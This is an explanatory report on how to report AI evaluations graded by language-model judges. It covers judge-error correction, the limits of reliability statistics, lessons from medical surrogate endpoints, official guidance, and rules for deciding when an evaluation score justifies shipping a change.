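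> A probably falls short of the release bar of 750 passes, despite a raw score of 760, but is probably better than B. B led by 450 to 420 on the 600 tasks with verified checks, and A led by 340 to 260 on the 400 tasks judged by a language model. The release verdict depends on the judge, whose plausible error is only just large enough to change the ranking. Experts graded 100 judged outputs from each system without knowing which system wrote them. By their grades, the judge accepted 96% of A's correct outputs and 90% of B's, and rejected 59% of A's incorrect outputs and 79% of B's. Correcting for these errors gives A 738 passes (95% interval 712 to 764) and B 704 (680 to 728), so A leads by 34 (−2 to 70). The judge overstated A's passes by an estimated 22, and anything over 10 puts A below the bar. It overstated A's lead by an estimated 16, and it would have to be 50 for the systems to be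 level. A judge from another company passed 24 fewer outputs from each system, which put A below the bar but still 50 ahead of B.

The intervals assume that the verified results and the experts' grades are correct. An evaluator who has audited the verified checks should use the corrected verified totals, which would widen the intervals considerably.

### Wording when no gold labels exist

Without gold labels, the evaluator doesn't know how large the judge's plausible error is, and so can't say whether the judge was decisive. The tipping point and the result with another judge are still available. The verdict should describe what the judge did, not how good the systems are:

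> A language-model judge scored A higher than B, and nobody has compared this judge's grades with experts' grades on these tasks. On the 600 tasks with verified checks, B led 450 to 420. On the 400 judged tasks, A led 340 to 260, which gives A the higher total, 760 to 710. A misses the release bar of 750 if the judge wrongly passed at least 11 more of A's outputs than it wrongly failed. With a second judge's grades, A fell below the bar but stayed ahead of B. These results don't establish that A is better than B or good enough to release.

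The evaluator can add error rates that others have published for the same judge, as long as the report names the tasks they come from. The report shouldn't call the judge "validated" just because a second judge agreed with it.

Another temptation is to report a reliability statistic, since some of these need only the judge's own scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why this doesn't work. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions out of prepared sentences, so the correct mark on each answer's ten-item checklist was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked them, and 180 of its responses were readable. One common statistic, KR-20, measures whether the checklist items rank the answers consistently:

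$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as meeting item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula does not use the correct marks. If the answers are all about equally good, $s^2$ is small and the coefficient is low, however accurate the judge is.

KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's marks and 0.5231 on the correct marks. A judge that never erred would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that value doesn't show that Haiku judged poorly. In simulations with Haiku's overall error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Two other statistics had the same fault. At pass marks of four to seven items, the correct marks scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85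 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, a classification measure.

Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a judge:

- Wherever a reliability figure appears, describe the set of answers: the number of checklist items, answers and questions, the spread of the correct totals, and the average correlation between items.
- Put every coefficient beside its value on the gold labels.
- Call the dependability index a dependability coefficient, and don't compare it with an accuracy.
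- Give the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, overall and for each checklist item, with intervals that allow for the similarity of answers to the same question.

Only the error rates describe the judge itself. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and missed 0.1% of the items they contained. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team can also use item-level rates to find which items to rewrite. An evaluator comparing systems should split the rates by system too, which Zhu's lines don't require.

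With a pass mark of five items, Haiku's pass-or-fail decision was right on 92.8% of the answers it scored, but on only 79.5% of all 210 if the 30 unreadable responses count as errors. A report should give both figures. The task was easier than most real grading because the prepared sentences recur word for word, so the 4.72% rate is probably too low for a realistic rubric, though the argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on it.

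### What carries over from medical trials

Medical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as strokes and deaths. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, set out an 11-item checklist for reporting such trials. They chose the items through two rounds of ratings by researchers, clinicians, regulators and patients, and then a meeting. The checklist also covers combined outcomes that include a surrogate, which are the closest match to a mixed AI evaluation.

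Most of the items carry over.

| Item | In a trial report | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1b.1 | Say in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate, and for what | Say beside the headline score that a judge's grade stands in for, say, solving the customer's problem |
| 6a.1 | Give the reason for using a surrogate | Say why the evaluator used a judge instead of a verified check or experts |
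| 6a.2 | Give the evidence that the surrogate is valid, and valid in this setting, or say there is none | Give the judge's error rates on these systems and tasks, or say that nobody measured them |
| 17a.1 | Report the effect on every component of a combined outcome | Report the verified and judged results separately |
| 22.1 | Interpret the result in light of the surrogate's known validity | Weaken the verdict to what the error rates support |
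| 22.2 | Say whether the trial could detect harms | Say which serious failures the rubric would miss |
| 22.3 | State any plans to measure the target outcome | State any plans for expert grading or a trial with users |
| 26.2 | Say how others can get data on both the surrogate and the target | Say how others can get outputs that have both judge scores and gold labels |

Under item 2.1, the introduction repeats the statement made in the abstract. Item 26.1, on telling participants about the surrogate before they enrol, applies only if the evaluation involves people. Item 7a.1 concerns whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit. An AI evaluator can rarely determine this, because it requires a record of past changes and how they affected users.

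The item on validity is the most demanding. Manyara and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that treats high blood pressure through the nerves to the kidneys. The trial used blood pressure as a surrogate, for which the evidence is unusually good. Across 123 trials of blood-pressure drugs with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the benefit varied between classes of drug, so Manyara and colleagues say in their model wording that the relationship still needs to be confirmed for renal denervation. Similarly, an evaluator who measured a judge's errors on last year's systems still needs to confirm that the results hold for newer ones.

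Manyara and colleagues also recommend recording the target outcome even when the surrogate is the main one. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the progression of a blood cancer, but more of the patients who took it died. Because the investigators had recorded deaths as well as progression, they found this out and stopped the trial early. An AI evaluator can similarly have experts grade a few of the judged outputs as a whole, without the rubric.

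A checklist can't make a surrogate valid. A trial report can satisfy item 6a.2 by admitting that there is no evidence its surrogate is valid, and Manyara and colleagues say the items don't oblige anyone to change a trial's design. Their pilot with eight investigators tested whether the items were clear, not whether they improve reports. But even an admission would be progress, because in a set of trials from 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity.

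### What official guidance asks about judges

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, for comment until the end of March. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice on judges. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

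The guidance tells evaluators to check a judge against human grades on a representative sample, and to grade every system with the same criteria, rubric and grader. It suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. It tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs along with the tested model's, since an average score is "insufficient" without them. It also expects them to justify automating the grading, because automation can end up "unintentionally privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest".

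This advice is sound, but an evaluator could follow it and still publish a misleading verdict. A sample that pools outputs from all systems can be representative and still hide a judge's leniency toward one of them. The guidance doesn't require evaluators to report the verified result on its own, the judge's error rates for each system, or a tipping point, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

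*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, begins its advice with the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform. This supports putting the decision in the first line of the template, because a judge's error can matter for one decision and not for another.

STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports, is narrower. Its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with the standard and argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts find weaknesses in the methods. The same argument applies to judges, because outside experts can't find flaws in an unpublished rubric.

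Many benchmark papers don't yet identify their graders precisely. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who audited twelve papers, call it "grader opacity" when a paper describes how its grader behaves but not which version produced the scores. They also rated each paper's overall disclosure from 0 to 1. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four older benchmarks 0.66. These ratings also cover things like cost and software settings, so they are a weak measure of how well papers identify their graders.

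### When a better score predicts a better product

A higher score may not justify a release, even if the judge grades exactly as experts do. Suppose a support chatbot's judge correctly recognises replies that answer the customer's question. A new version writes more thorough replies and scores higher, but the product gets worse because customers find the replies tiring and ask for a person instead.

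Schultzberg therefore separates agreement on outputs from the requirement that changes raising the evaluation score also tend to improve the outcome with real users. A team can check this requirement only with past changes that have both an evaluation result and an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to randomly chosen users. Medicine has the same requirement, because a surrogate measure can predict which patients will survive without predicting which treatments will save them.

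With such a record, a team can sort each new change by the chance that acting on the score would be a mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such chance the team will accept.

- Ship the change if the chance that its real effect is zero or negative is at most $\alpha$.
- Drop it if the chance that its real effect is positive is at most $\alpha$.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

Schultzberg works this out for the case in which the true effects of past changes follow a normal distribution. If a new change gains $x$ on the evaluation, its predicted real gain $m$ and the variance $v$ around that prediction are

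$$m = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma^2}(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma^2}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average effects of past changes on the evaluation ($S$) and on users ($Y$). The $\Omega$ terms are the variances of those effects and the covariance between them, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the new evaluation result. A noisier evaluation has a larger $\sigma$, which pulls the prediction toward the average past change.

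In Schultzberg's example, evaluation scores explain 60% of the variance in real effects, which would be a strong relationship. The formulas give these decisions at an $\alpha$ of 10%.

| Gain on the evaluation, in points | Predicted real gain, in points | Chance that the real effect is zero or negative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
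| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Drop |

The team can ship a change without an A/B test only if it gains at least 2.94 points, and can drop one without a test only if it loses at least 3.02. About 14% of changes gain enough to ship and 6% lose enough to drop, so even with this good evaluation, four in five changes need an A/B test. If the standard error doubled from one point to two, the shipping threshold would rise to 5.18 points.

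The right $\alpha$ depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a harmful release does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even chance of harm is 10%. A much higher $\alpha$ may be reasonable for a headline change, which takes a minute to reverse.

The record of past changes has to be large. Schultzberg simulated teams with an $\alpha$ of 5% that estimated the relationship from their own records. With 200 past changes, on average they shipped fewer harmful changes than the limit allowed, but 13% of the simulated teams exceeded it. With 100 past changes, 20% did. The changes must also be similar in kind. In one constructed case, evaluation scores predicted nothing within either of two groups of changes, yet pooling the groups made the scores appear to explain 81% of the variance in real effects. Even a large, uniform record doesn't protect against judge error that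 varies by system.

### All 183 headlines go to a test

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the real outcome was how often people clicked.

After a correction for measurement noise, the ratings explained about 2% of the variance in clicks. To be safe to ship at an $\alpha$ of 10%, a headline needed a rating improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale. That was impossible, so the rule sent all 183 headlines to an A/B test.

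This is no surprise, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding the information that the judge rewarded. The test supports the claim that the rule fails safely, but it isn't evidence that judges in general fail to predict what users do, since a judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. Noise explains little of the weak relationship, because the ratings and the click rates were both fairly precise. A team that had checked only whether the judge's ratings matched people's ratings of clarity could have found excellent agreement and then chosen headlines that didn't increase clicks.

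A team that uses the rule to ship high-scoring changes without a test also stops learning how those changes affect users, so it loses the evidence that the rule still works. The results of the remaining A/B tests can look the same as before even if customers' needs shift or developers learn to write for the judge. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that the rule would ship and, if necessary, of those it would drop. The choice has to be random because a team learns nothing about the releases it trusts if it tests only the ones it doubts.

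Audits of this kind detect large failures much sooner than small ones. Even if each A/B test measured the real effect exactly, a team would need 29 consecutive audited releases with no harmful ones to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% are harmful. At the rate in Schultzberg's example, producing 29 such releases takes about 200 proposed changes.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

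A verdict can be too weak to publish as a finding but still good enough to act on. In the model paragraph, the interval for A's lead over B includes zero. But if the developer has to use one of the two and they cost the same, A is the sensible choice, because the chance that A is really ahead is about 97% on the same assumptions as the intervals. Waiting for certainty would mean using B, which is probably worse, in the meantime.

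The release bar is different because A has only about a one in five chance of truly passing 750 tasks, and the developer presumably set the bar to prevent the damage a worse system would do. A limited trial with a small share of customers would be easier to defend than a full release, provided the developer can withdraw the system quickly and measures what happens to those customers. If the harm would be severe or irreversible, a raw score that clears the bar by ten tasks does not justify going ahead.

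This problem is harder with safety thresholds, because the most capable models can saturate the tests. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. The model passes nearly every automated test of research skill, so the developer can no longer use them to show that it is below the threshold. The developer instead asks 20 employees who use the model, and all 20 say it couldn't replace a junior colleague, so the developer concludes that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

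Here the verdict rests entirely on a proxy, the employees' opinion. All 20 employees agreed, but if they were a random sample, up to about 14% of similar employees might still disagree (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Asking more people would narrow that range without showing whether the majority is right. The employees all work for a company that benefits from the answer, may have used the model on similar work, and may all underestimate the model for the same reason.

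To assess a verdict that rests on a survey of employees, readers need to know how the developer chose the employees, exactly what it asked them, every answer they gave, including the doubtful ones, and whether anyone changed an answer after a follow-up conversation. The developer should also say that the automated tests did not rule the capability out. It would help if the developer set the question, and the number of "yes" answers that would trigger the safeguards, before anyone sees the model. Otherwise it could get three "yes" answers out of 20 and only then decide that three is too few to trigger them.

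Sometimes a more direct measurement is possible. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. If the concern is biological weapons, for example, this is closer to what matters than a score on biology questions. In November 2026 NIST released a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until February 22. Uplift studies need human participants and take much longer than a benchmark, so developers will probably keep making some threshold decisions by opinion.

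### A single number or a fuller report

There is a good case for a single headline number. Most readers want to know which system to use and won't read seven items about a judge. A single score that the evaluator defined in advance also limits selective reporting. If a report gives separate results for verified tasks, judged tasks and two different judges, each company can quote the result that makes its system look best. These results are also noisier than the total because each covers fewer tasks.

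Medical trials use a workable compromise in which investigators name one primary outcome in advance and base the trial's conclusion on it. If that outcome combines several components, under item 17a.1 they should also report the effect on each, preferably in the main text. An AI evaluator can likewise keep 760 as A's official score and print it as "760 of 1,000 (420 of 600 verified, 340 of 400 judged)". Readers can then compare A's line with B's to see where the lead comes from.

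The costs of the other items vary widely.

| Item | Cost in the running example |
|---|---|
| Separate verified and judged results | None, if the evaluator kept a scoring record |
| Tipping point in net errors | A few minutes of arithmetic |
| Result with another judge | 800 judge calls |
| Error rates for each system | 200 expert grades, or about 50 hours at 15 minutes each |

The Network's guidance leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. The table suggests starting with the quickest items, because they also show whether the slowest one is necessary. If A had led by 430 on the verified tasks alone, no result on the 400 judged tasks could have put B ahead, and an evaluator who needed only the ranking could have saved the 50 hours. When a model clears a release bar by ten passes, the expert grades are probably the best use of limited resources.

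Evaluators can have good reason to keep test questions and outputs confidential. Developers can train on published questions, and outputs about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. But the totals, the judge's two-by-two table for each system and the tipping point reveal no questions or answers, so an evaluator who can publish the headline score can nearly always publish them too.
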